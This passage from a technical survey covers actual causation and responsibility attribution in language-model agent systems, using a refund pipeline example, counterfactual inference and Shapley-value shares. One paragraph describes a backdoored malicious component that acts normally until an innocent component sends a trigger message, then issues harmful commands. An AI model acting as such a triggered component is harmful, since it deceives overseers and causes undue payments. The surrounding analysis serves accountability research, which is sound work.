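Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on three card games, measuring the work in simulated game steps. In Euchre with ten cards per player, it always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 steps, whereas an exhaustive search of one game could take more than 10 billion. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because an exhaustive search also proves that nothing is missing, which the method, a tree search, can't do. They also compared it with a brute-force search of the same tree,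 counting only the steps each needed to reach the right answer. The new method needed about a fifth as many steps in one setting and at least 30% fewer in several others.

Card games are quick to simulate, but a step in an agent system may be a call to a language model. At one second per call, 420,000 calls would take almost five days if they ran one after another.

The structure of a system can make the search for causes easier. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows this for fault trees, which engineers use to describe how component failures combine to make a system fail. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) gives a more general method, which starts with the variables that directly affect the outcome and works backwards from any causes it finds there. The method depends on an accurate diagram of what affects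 what.

Reyd and colleagues tested this on 300 small random models. With a correct diagram, the method found exactly the right causes in every model. It did so in only 40% of models when they removed up to one true link per variable, and in 14% when they removed up to two. Adding one or two false links per variable did not affect accuracy, though it roughly doubled the number of calculations. An investigator who reconstructs dependencies from a log should therefore keep doubtful links when using such a method, even though Zhao's results suggest many of them may be wrong.

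### The dispute over intuitions

In each of these arguments, someone tells a story, most readers agree about what caused the outcome, and a definition gives a different answer. This is a weak foundation if people's intuitions differ. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that it is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes decades of proposals and counterexamples, which still continue, and notes that some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) counts seven definitions by Andreas and Günther alone, who sort them into three competing types. Beckers argues that the latest definition belongs to all three.

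The disagreements can affect practical cases, such as whether a checker's failure to respond caused a payment that the system made by default. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance) does not count doing nothing as an actual cause, though it allows that an agent may be responsible for doing nothing in another sense. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), which applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to systems of language-model agents, treats the failure to take a required action as a possible cause like any other.

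Halpern's main response to awkward cases is to consider what is normal, an idea he had already added to the older versions in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so all three Halpern–Pearl versions count the antidote as a cause of survival. This seems wrong, since nobody would have poisoned the coffee without the antidote. Halpern therefore accepts a witness only if its altered run is at least as normal as the actual one. This excludes the run in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote, because it contradicts the assassin's policy.

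Triantafyllou and colleagues reply that normality can't fix the water and wine example. The victim survives only if the antidote and the poison end up in the same drink, which is abnormal because the assassin wants to kill and can see where the antidote is. If every such run is rejected, the bodyguard no longer counts as a cause, but neither does the assassin, and the death is left without a cause.

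I find this reply convincing for that story, but the definition from Triantafyllou and colleagues does not make normality unnecessary. In Halpern's coffee example, the smallest change that leads to a death is to remove the antidote and have the assassin add the poison anyway. The assassin's information state changes, so the poisoning becomes a contingency, and the antidote is again a cause of survival. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that their definition can also be combined with normality.

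*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) observes that people who agree about how a case works may still disagree about its causes because they have different ideas of what is normal.

### The causes of the refund

The original refund run is simpler because it has only one checker. Suppose that, under the noise terms of that run, the planner would have declined the refund if the summary had been correct. Then a correct summary, a decision by the planner to decline, or a rejection by the checker would each have prevented the payment, so each of the three errors is a but-for cause by itself. Each is also a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition and under the 2022 definition, so the choice among these definitions does not affect the result.

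But none of these definitions singles out one component. Normality might, if we use the system's error rates as a rough measure of it:

| Change | Altered run | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None (the actual run) | Wrong summary, proposal, approval | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 |
| The reader gets the summary right | Right summary, no proposal | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| The planner declines | Wrong summary, no proposal | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
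| The checker rejects | Wrong summary, proposal, rejection | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 |

The run in which the planner declines is less normal than the actual one, so under Halpern's rule the planner's proposal no longer counts as a cause. The reader's error is the strongest candidate, because correcting it leads to the most normal run. This matches the earlier observation that the proposal was sensible given the summary. But if the shop had told the planner to check every order record itself, we might regard declining as normal, and the proposal would then count as a cause again.

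A component can cause an outcome without being at fault, and an attacker can exploit this. Du and Chen describe a malicious component that behaves properly unless an innocent component sends a certain message, and then issues a harmful command. In the refund system, a compromised planner could propose undue refunds only when the summary mentions a delivery date. A correct summary that mentioned one would then be a but-for cause of the payment. The 2022 definition would also count it as a cause because, unlike the bodyguard's choice, the summary makes a difference to the outcome. Du and Chen therefore hold a component culpable only if it also breached a duty that the system had recorded for it.

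Whether the reader's error is a cause also depends on the assumption about the planner, because the log does not show what the planner would have done with a correct summary. If the planner would have proposed the refund anyway, the error made no difference to the payment and is not a cause under any of these definitions.

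## What one run cannot reveal about what would have happened

An investigator can correct the summary in the refund run and run the system again from that point, but this doesn't show what the planner would have done in the original run if the summary had been correct.

### New chance or the same chance

Suppose the investigator does this a thousand times. The planner proposes a refund in about 10% of the re-runs and the checker approves about half of those proposals, so the system pays in about 5%. If "do" marks a value that the investigator sets by hand,

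P(refund | do(summary right)) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

This is an intervention, and every re-run draws new noise terms for the planner and the checker, so a correct summary did not necessarily have a 95% chance of averting the refund in the original run. Some re-runs avoid the payment only because the checker rejects a proposal, whereas in the original run it approved one.

To answer the counterfactual question, we hold the noise terms at their values in the original run. The trace doesn't record these values, but it contains evidence about them. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) discusses a patient who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. If she died soon after the refusal, her cancer was probably aggressive, so scans are less likely to have saved her than they would be to have saved a patient who died two years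 later. An average over all patients would not show this difference.

### Infer, change, recompute

Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, computes counterfactuals in three stages: abduction, action and prediction. To apply them, we have to specify how the planner's noise term works. Suppose that, like the reader's, it is a random number u between 0 and 1. If the summary is wrong, the planner proposes a refund when u is below 0.9. If the summary is right, it does so only when u is below 0.1.

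1. **Infer the noise.** The planner proposed a refund after a wrong summary, so u was somewhere between 0 and 0.9. The checker's noise term was one that leads to approval.
2. **Change the action.** We set the summary to "right" and leave the other equations alone.
3. **Recompute.** The planner now proposes a refund only if u is below 0.1, which has probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If it does, the checker approves, because it receives the same proposal with the same noise.

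A correct summary would therefore have averted the refund with probability 8/9, or about 0.89.

### Two planners that no experiment can tell apart

The result depends on the rule we chose for u. The table compares that rule (planner A) with another one (planner B).

| | u from 0 to 0.1 | u from 0.1 to 0.9 | u from 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both planners, wrong summary | Propose | Propose | Decline |
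| Planner A, right summary | Propose | Decline | Decline |
| Planner B, right summary | Decline | Decline | Propose |

Both planners propose a refund after 90% of wrong summaries and 10% of right ones. But u was below 0.9 in this run, so with planner B a correct summary would certainly have prevented the refund. We can't find out which planner we have by collecting more runs, because in each run we see the response to only one summary under one draw of the noise. The counterfactual is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would be consistent with more than one answer.

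With more than two possible outcomes, mechanisms that produce the same probabilities can imply entirely different counterfactual outcomes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four possible outcomes, of which the second occurred. An intervention changes their probabilities from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Two mechanisms reproduce all of these probabilities, but the intervention would certainly have changed the outcome to the third under one mechanism and to the fourth under the other.

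### The probability of necessity

Although the data don't fix the answer, they can limit it. The *probability of necessity*, or PN, is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the narrowest limits that the data allow. Let p₁ be the refund rate after wrong summaries (0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45) and p₀ the rate after right ones (0.05). Then:

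max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

For the refund, the lower limit is (0.45 − 0.05)/0.45, or about 0.89, and the upper limit is 1. Out of 100 equally likely settings of the noise terms, 45 lead to a refund after a wrong summary and 5 after a correct one. At most 5 of those 45 also lead to a refund after a correct summary, so a correct summary would prevent between 40 and 45 of the 45 refunds. Planner A gives the lower limit and planner B the upper one.

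The lower limit also equals 1 − p₀/p₁, so PN is above one half whenever the ratio p₁/p₀ is above 2. Courts have often accepted such a ratio as sufficient for legal responsibility, because a PN above one half means "more probable than not". For the refund, the ratio is 9.

These limits assume *no confounding*, meaning nothing else makes the runs with wrong summaries differ from the others in how likely they are to end in a refund. A second assumption, *monotonicity*, reduces the range to its lower limit. Here it means a wrong summary never prevents a refund that a right one would have led to. This is plausible but could fail, since a garbled summary might lead a language model to decline a refund it would otherwise have proposed. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity but can't confirm it.

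### Hidden common influences

The no-confounding assumption often fails in agent systems, because components may share a memory or run on the same model. Suppose the planner never reads the summary but shares a memory with the reader. In 20% of runs, that memory contains a false note that the shop has extended its refund period. The reader's summary is always wrong when the note is present and always right otherwise. The planner proposes a refund with probability 0.9 when the note is present and 0.1 when it is absent.

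| | Summary affects planner | Note affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Archived runs with wrong summaries that end in a refund | 45% | 45% |
| Archived runs with right summaries that end in a refund | 5% | 5% |
| Runs that end in a refund when the investigator always sets the summary to "right" | 5% | 13% |
| Probability that a right summary would have averted this refund | 89% to 100% | 0% |

The archive looks the same in both systems, so only the intervention can distinguish them. Using one model as both reader and checker can create the same false impression as the badly scanned orders described earlier, because an order that causes an error in one role may also cause one in the other.

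When there may be confounding, Tian and Pearl combine archived runs with experiments. The lower limit (or zero, if the result is negative) becomes

[P(refund) − P(refund | do(summary right))] / P(wrong summary and refund)

In both systems, 13% of all runs end in a refund, and 9% have both a wrong summary and a refund. If the summary affects the planner, the lower limit is (0.13 − 0.05)/0.09, again about 0.89. With the shared note, the lower limit is (0.13 − 0.13)/0.09 = 0 and the upper limit is still 1. So the experiment removes the evidence that the reader was responsible but doesn't rule out that it was, because a correct summary might prevent some refunds and cause equally many others. A full trace could rule it out by showing that the planner never received the summary.

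Experiments alone can also mislead. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of 1,000 patients die when researchers give them a drug, compared with 14 of 1,000 without it. The usual formula puts the probability that the drug caused a given user's death at (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125. But among people who choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die. Together, both sets of figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, because the patients who would have died anyway had avoided it. An investigator who tests the refund system on randomly chosen orders could make a similar mistake if the reader tends to misread an unusual kind of order.

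A narrow range can be wrong too. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) has an example with an exposure, an intermediate step, an outcome and a background factor that affects all three. The correct range for the probability that the exposure caused the outcome is 0 to 0.21. Using the intermediate step but ignoring the background factor gives 0.24 to 0.59, which doesn't overlap with the correct range.

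### The Gumbel-max model

To get a single number instead of a range, an investigator has to assume a mechanism. Oberst and Sontag propose the *Gumbel-max model*, which chooses among options as follows:

1. Take the logarithm of each option's probability.
2. Add a separate noise value to each: g = −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Choose the option with the highest total.

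This method selects each option with exactly its stated probability. For a counterfactual, we infer noise values that would have produced the observed choice, replace the original probabilities with the new ones, and choose again with the same noise.

The model has *counterfactual stability*, which means that if outcome i occurred, the counterfactual result can be outcome j only if the intervention multiplied j's probability by more than it multiplied i's. In the example with four outcomes, the second outcome's probability stayed the same and the third's fell, so stability rules out the mechanism that switches to the third.

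With only two options, stability implies monotonicity. Correcting the summary multiplies the probability of a proposal by 1/9 and the probability of declining by 9, so a planner that declined after the wrong summary can't switch to a proposal after the right one. Planner A fits this description. The Gumbel-max model returns the lower limit, 0.89, because it assumes stability, not because of anything in the trace.

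Haugh and Singal show that stability can be the wrong assumption. Suppose patients have a "bad", "better" or "best" outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, stability allows a patient whose outcome was "better" without treatment to have had a "bad" one with it, because the probability of "bad" stayed the same while that of "better" fell. Haugh and Singal also found that models other than the Gumbel-max model satisfy stability, so assuming it doesn't determine a single answer.

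*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives an example in which the same data lead to three different answers. The question is which of two states a system would have reached from a different starting point, where the ordinary probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Without further assumptions, each counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. The paper's own method combines stability with a rule that the counterfactual cannot make the observed outcome less likely, or make an outcome that could have occurred but didn't more likely. This gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

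The choice also affects published comparisons of the definitions of cause. Triantafyllou and colleagues used Gumbel-max models in their card-game experiments, so their numerical results depend partly on this assumption.

### Keeping a language model's noise

Ordinary software generates a language model's sampling noise, so a provider could record it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a sampler that chooses each token by the Gumbel-max method and saves the random-number generator's state at every token. To examine what the model would have written after a different word, a researcher changes the word and regenerates the text after it with the saved noise.

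In one test, a captain's name in a story was changed from Lyra to Maeve. With new noise, the rest of the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the saved noise, it matched for longer before diverging. Across 4,000 such changes to the output of two small models, saved noise kept the text closer to the original than new noise did. Stability should produce this result, so it isn't independent evidence that the counterfactuals are right. Stability is also no longer guaranteed when unlikely tokens are excluded before sampling, as they are in many systems.

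If nobody saved the noise, investigators can still infer values that fit the text. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) draw noise values that would have given each observed token the highest total of score plus noise, then reuse those values with a changed model. Since many noise values fit the same text, this gives a range of possible continuations instead of one.

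An investigator of the refund run would need considerable help from the planner's provider:

- **With saved noise,** the provider must have recorded the generator's state for every token and kept the same model version and sampling method. A random seed alone is not enough if the change comes partway through the output, because the random numbers would then fall on different tokens.
- **With inferred noise,** the investigator needs the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, both for the original text and for the new one, which text-only interfaces don't provide.

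With saved noise, the planner either proposes the refund again or doesn't, so the answer is no longer a probability. But a provider could switch to another sampler with the same probabilities and get different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the Gumbel-max mechanism does not follow from the probabilities, and justify using it because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choice.

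The noise is also tied to positions in the text, not to decisions. If a correct summary makes the planner's reasoning ten words longer, the noise that originally affected the word "refund" will affect some other word. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in a text game. An agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. Had it met a lion, option 2 would have meant confronting the lion. Keeping the token-level noise makes the agent more likely to choose option 2 again, although its first choice was cautious.

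Pona and colleagues therefore classify the action by its meaning, for example as cautious or bold, work out the counterfactual meaning, and then find actions that fit it. The method requires only samples from the model. In three sets of tests, the resulting actions matched the meaning of the originals more consistently than those produced by token-level methods. But the method aims for this match, and the tests had no true counterfactual to compare with. The result also depends on which meanings the investigator distinguishes.

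### Data that narrow the range and assumptions that hide it

The most useful extra data explain why the same component behaves differently from run to run. Suppose the shop's records show that the planner always proposes refunds for loyal customers, who are 10% of all customers, and proposes them for others only after a wrong summary. This fits the original rates if the planner proposes refunds after 89% of wrong summaries for the other customers. A correct summary would certainly have prevented the refund in this run if the customer was not loyal, and would have made no difference if the customer was. Recording whether the customer was loyal therefore replaces the range with a definite answer. *Causes of Effects* (2021) shows more generally how combining such background data with a causal diagram can narrow the range. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026)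 extends this to diagrams that investigators only partly know.

Data on intermediate steps can also narrow the range by lowering its upper limit, though they leave the lower limit unchanged. In an example from *The Probability of Causation* (2017), such data narrow the range from 0.6–1 to 0.6–0.76. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the benefit diminishes as investigators add similar steps, and that even infinite data on them wouldn't determine the exact probability. In the refund run, the intermediate steps don't help, because the payment already implies a proposal and an approval.

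More runs of the same kind only make the estimates of the limits more precise. Suppose the shop has 100 archived runs with wrong summaries, 45 of which ended in a refund, and 400 with right summaries, 20 of which did. The 95% intervals for the two rates are about 36–55% and 3–8%. With the low end of the first interval and the high end of the second, the lower limit is about 0.79 instead of 0.89. A larger archive would bring it closer to 0.89 but would never rule out planner B.

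*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates limits that allow for both problems, and uses them to find the fewest changed actions that would reliably have led to a better outcome. These limits are much safer than a single Gumbel-max figure, but they still depend on the assumption of stability and the rule about unobserved outcomes, so they don't cover every mechanism that fits the data.

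Other assumptions produce a precise figure without adding evidence. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant whose treatment of a patient fails. It estimates an 82% chance that the treatment would have succeeded if the clinician had overridden the assistant at one particular step. The estimate assumes independent noise terms and a condition called *noise monotonicity*, which limits how the same noise can act under different circumstances. For every system of the kind studied, some model meets this condition and reproduces all of the system's ordinary probabilities, so no number of runs could show that the condition is false.

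## Dividing responsibility among components

All three errors in the refund run are causes of the payment, at least if the planner would have declined after a correct summary. But the shop can't tell from a list of causes which component mattered most, or how to share the cost of the mistake. It needs numbers for that, and different ways of calculating them give very different results.

### How far an action was from being pivotal

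Chockler and Halpern base their degree of responsibility on how close an action came to being *pivotal*, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. If k is the smallest number of other actions that would have to change before this one became pivotal, then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An action that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose five reviewers decide on refunds by majority vote, and they approve one by 3–2. Each of the three who approved it could have stopped it by voting the other way, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The two who voted against it have degree 0. If all five approve, the refund still passes 4–1 when one vote changes. Two other reviewers have to switch before a given reviewer's vote is pivotal, so k is 2 and each reviewer has degree 1/3.

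These degrees sum to 3 after the 3–2 vote and to 5/3 after the 5–0 vote. Because the total varies, the shop can't use them directly to split a bill. They are better suited to measuring redundancy, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to assess fault tolerance. If all five reviewers correctly reject a refund, each has degree 1/3 for the rejection, and the system could have withstood two wrong votes. A component with degree 1 for a correct result is a single point of failure.

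The degree of responsibility, like the causes themselves, depends on which variables the model includes. In the Suzy and Billy example, if the model includes only who threw, Suzy's throw has degree 1/2, because Billy's throw has to change before the outcome depends on hers. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, her throw has degree 1, because we can hold "Billy's rock hit" at its actual value, "no", which doesn't count as a change.

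### A component that would have erred again

A component may act several times in one run, so it needs a score that covers all its actions. In their 2022 work on definitions of cause, Triantafyllou and colleagues write a component's Chockler–Halpern score as m/k, where m is the number of the component's actions in a cause and k is the total number of actions in that cause and its contingency. If a component belongs to several causes, it receives the highest of their values.

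This score has a flaw. Suppose the refund system has the planner reconsider every request it declines. A cautious planner would decline again, while a stubborn one would propose the refund. In the run, either planner proposes the refund on its first look, and the checker approves it.

For the cautious planner, declining once would have prevented the payment, so its score is 1. For the stubborn planner, we also have to set the result of its second look to "no proposal", just as we had to stop the assassin from using the second chance to poison the water. The cause and the contingency then contain one action each, so the stubborn planner scores 1/2 and gets less responsibility for the mistake, even though it was more strongly disposed to make it.

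Triantafyllou and colleagues remove the flaw by leaving a component's own actions in the contingency out of k. Both planners then have a score of 1. They also replace the highest value with a weighted average over every pair of a cause and a witness:

degree of component i = Σ b(c) × m(c)/k(c), divided by Σ b(c)

The sum runs over all pairs c, and b(c) is the weight of pair c. A component that belongs to no cause gets 0. The formula describes a family of methods because the investigator chooses the weights. The investigator can count each cause once, count each alternative action that would have changed the outcome, count every witness, or give more weight to changes that would have improved the result more.

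The choice matters even in the simple card game that ended 0–0, where responsibility shifted from one agent to its teammate as the weights took in more detail. This happened partly because the teammate had three alternative opening cards that could have changed the result, while the first agent had only two. A language model's alternatives are much harder to count because it could have worded its output in countless ways, so counting each cause once is probably the safest choice for agent systems.

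The refund run has three causes with one action each. With equal weights, each component scores 1 for its own error and 0 for the other two, so its degree of responsibility is 1/3.

### The Shapley value of the refund

Neither method accounts for probabilities. The checker approves every second proposal and the reader misreads one order in five, but both get the same score. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, can reflect such differences.

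Let v(S) be the chance of a refund when the components in the set S keep the actions they took in the run and the others act afresh, responding to what they receive with their usual probabilities. The share of component i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of components, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. Imagine fixing the components' actions one at a time, in every possible order. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i, and the second is the amount that fixing i then adds to the chance of a refund.

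For the refund system, an approval pays nothing unless there is a proposal to approve:

| Actions kept from the run | Chance of a refund |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.13 |
| Reader's | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Planner's | 0.50 |
| Checker's | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 |
| Reader's and planner's | 0.50 |
| Reader's and checker's | 0.90 |
| Planner's and checker's | 1 |
| All three | 1 |

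With three components there are six orders:

| Order | Reader adds | Planner adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, planner, checker | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reader, checker, planner | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Planner, reader, checker | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Planner, checker, reader | 0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Checker, reader, planner | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Checker, planner, reader | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
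| **Average** | **0.21** | **0.29** | **0.37** |

The shares add up to 0.87. The remaining 0.13 is the chance that the system would have refunded such an order anyway, and it is not assigned to any component. The reader has the smallest share, even though the problem began with its summary, because the summary can affect the payment only through the proposal and adds nothing once the proposal is fixed.

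Four properties make the Shapley value attractive:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the whole effect, v(all) − v(none).
- **Symmetry.** Two components that always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Null player.** A component that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Monotonicity.** A component's share depends only on the amounts it adds, and does not fall if those amounts rise.

H. P. Young proved in 1985 that no other division has all four properties. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this result in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition*.

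The three methods give quite different pictures of the same run:

| Method | Reader | Planner | Checker | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted family, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.87 |

They also use different evidence. If the planner would have proposed this refund even after a correct summary, the reader's error was not a cause. The reader's score in the first two rows would drop to 0, and with equal weights the planner and the checker would each get 1/2. The Shapley shares would stay the same because they are computed from fresh draws of the noise terms, not the values in this run. They measure how much each action raised the chance of a refund, not whether it made a difference to this refund.

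The calculation needs v for every set of components, and each extra component doubles the number of sets. In real systems the probabilities are also unknown, so investigators have to estimate v by re-running the system.

### What the other components do instead

Young's proof shows how to divide v but not how to choose it. Choosing v requires deciding what the components outside S do, and this *baseline* can change the result completely.

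In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) assume that the components outside S do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. They illustrate this with two self-driving vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If both vehicles brake, the first fails to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The vehicles crash if neither stops. In this example, neither brakes.

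If both had braked, the chance of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. The shares are therefore:

First vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Both vehicles did the same thing, but the one with the better brakes bears more responsibility because it could have done more to prevent the crash. The total of 0.88 leaves out the risk that neither vehicle could have avoided.

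Mu and Najib also claim that a component's responsibility for "either of two outcomes" never exceeds the sum of its responsibilities for each. Their proof fails because it assumes that the minimum of a sum is at most the sum of the minima, when it is actually at least that sum. This doesn't affect the shares above or their total of 0.88.

The refund run shows how much depends on the baseline:

| What components outside S do | Reader | Planner | Checker | Sum |
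|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act as they usually do | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| The reader is always right; the others act as usual | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Each does the right thing given its summary, or the order record in the checker's case | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Do whatever best prevents the refund | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

In the last row, the reader has no share of the responsibility. Either the planner or the checker could have stopped the refund regardless of what was in the summary, so the reader's error never changes the outcome.

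Using the components' usual behaviour as the baseline has a different weakness, which is that a component gets no share for an error it always makes. If the reader misread every such order instead of one in five, its share would fall from 0.21 to 0, and the planner and checker would get 0.075 and 0.475. A checker that approved everything would also get 0. This baseline therefore suits an engineer who wants to know what was unusual about a run. To assess components against their duties, an investigator needs a baseline of correct behaviour, and has to state what correct behaviour would have been.

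### Where one component ends and the next begins

Suppose an engineer divides the planner into two modules. One decides whether to propose a refund, and the other writes the proposal and always follows the decision. The system behaves exactly as before, but the Shapley value now has four components to consider:

| | Reader | Planner | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner as one component | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
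| Planner as two modules | 0.13 | 0.33 (0.17 for each module) | 0.40 |

The reader loses more than a third of its share because its summary matters only when neither planning module has been fixed yet, which happens in fewer of the possible orders when there are two planning modules. Chen and colleagues treated the modules of a single software agent as separate components in their benchmark. This is reasonable for finding a fault, but it would affect any Shapley shares calculated from the same runs.

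The Chockler–Halpern degree has a similar problem. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and back the same winner. The voter with 3 votes has a degree of 1/2 if the larger block can split 4–4, because the 3 votes can then decide the result. The degree is 0 if the larger block must be cast together, because the 3 votes can then never change the result.

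No single list of components is correct, but investigators can fix the list before calculating anything, preferably dividing the system by who could repair or replace each part. They can then check whether a reasonable alternative list changes the ranking. Here the ranking stays the same, with the checker first and the reader last.

### Influence that passes through other components

An action may affect the outcome mainly because of how other components respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician who can override it. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient does badly. Recommending treatment E would have led to a better outcome, but perhaps only because the clinician would have rejected E and chosen something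 else. In that case, the AI's choice affected the outcome even though E was not a better treatment.

An *agent-specific effect* measures the influence that passes through chosen components, here the clinician. It involves three versions of the run:

1. Change the AI's recommendation to E, let everything respond, and note what the clinician does from then on.
2. Take the actual run, with treatment C, and note what the AI did later.
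3. Keep treatment C and the AI's actual later actions, but make the clinician act as in version 1.

The effect is the difference in the chance of the outcome between versions 3 and 2.

Older methods use *path-specific effects*, which switch off some links in the causal diagram and compare only two versions. These methods can miss reactions that develop over time. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different first recommendation may change the patient's condition, and therefore the clinician's later choices. The path-specific effect that Triantafyllou and colleagues examine is always zero here because the clinician does not respond to the recommendation itself.

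They tested the measure in a sepsis simulator in which both the AI and the clinician were computed policies. From failed treatments, they selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. They varied the clinician's trust in the AI, which sets how often the clinician overrides it. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. This effect fell as trust rose and reached zero for a clinician who never overrode the AI. The path-specific measure could still be positive for such a clinician, which makes little sense.

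The measure depends on the assumption of noise monotonicity from the previous section. In a different simulation, where the correct values were known, using a wrong version of the assumption could cause large errors. The trends in the sepsis results held under five other versions of the assumption, but the true values for sepsis are unknown.

Effects through individual components don't simply add up. Suppose that if the summary in the refund run had been correct, the planner would have declined to propose a refund, leaving the checker with nothing to approve. Changing only the planner's action to what it would have been in that case prevents the refund. Changing only the checker's action in the same way also prevents it. Each change has an effect of 1 on its own, and the two together also have an effect of 1, rather than 2.

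In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition* (2024), Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by applying the Shapley value to agent-specific effects, which gives the planner and the checker 1/2 each. They first separate influence through other agents from influence through the environment. In their example, where the clinician could have overridden the AI at step 10, the calculation compares three cases:

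- In the actual run, the treatment fails.
- If the clinician's action at step 10 stays the same, but both the clinician and the AI later act as they would have done after the override, the chance of success is about 0.37.
- If the clinician overrides the AI and everything responds, the chance is about 0.82.

Of the total effect of 0.82, 0.37 (about 46%) passes through later actions, and the rest (about 54%) passes through the patient's condition. The Shapley value divides the 0.37 between the clinician and the AI, and gives the AI the larger part. The rest is divided among the patient's later states according to how much knowing each state would reduce the uncertainty about the effect. Almost all of it goes to the state at step 13.

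In a larger test with 8,728 alternative actions from the sepsis simulator, the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, as they must by definition, and the clinician's share again fell to zero when the clinician fully trusted the AI.

In another experiment, closer to current agent systems, a language model acted as planner and told two other agents which objects to pick up and deliver. The researchers made one of these agents pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was told to fetch. The planner then instructed it to deliver the object to the green location. The Shapley value still attributed none of the effect through agents to the planner and all of it to the agent that had picked up the wrong object.

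The planner gets zero because the method holds the other agents' movements fixed when it changes the planner's instruction, so the change cannot affect the result. Any coordinating model that acts only through other agents will get zero for the same reason. A zero is therefore not evidence that the coordinator had no influence.

### What a component could have known

None of these scores depends on what a component knew, and their designers do not present them as moral verdicts. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness formula does account for knowledge, because it calculates δ, the rise in the probability of the bad outcome, from a given set of beliefs.

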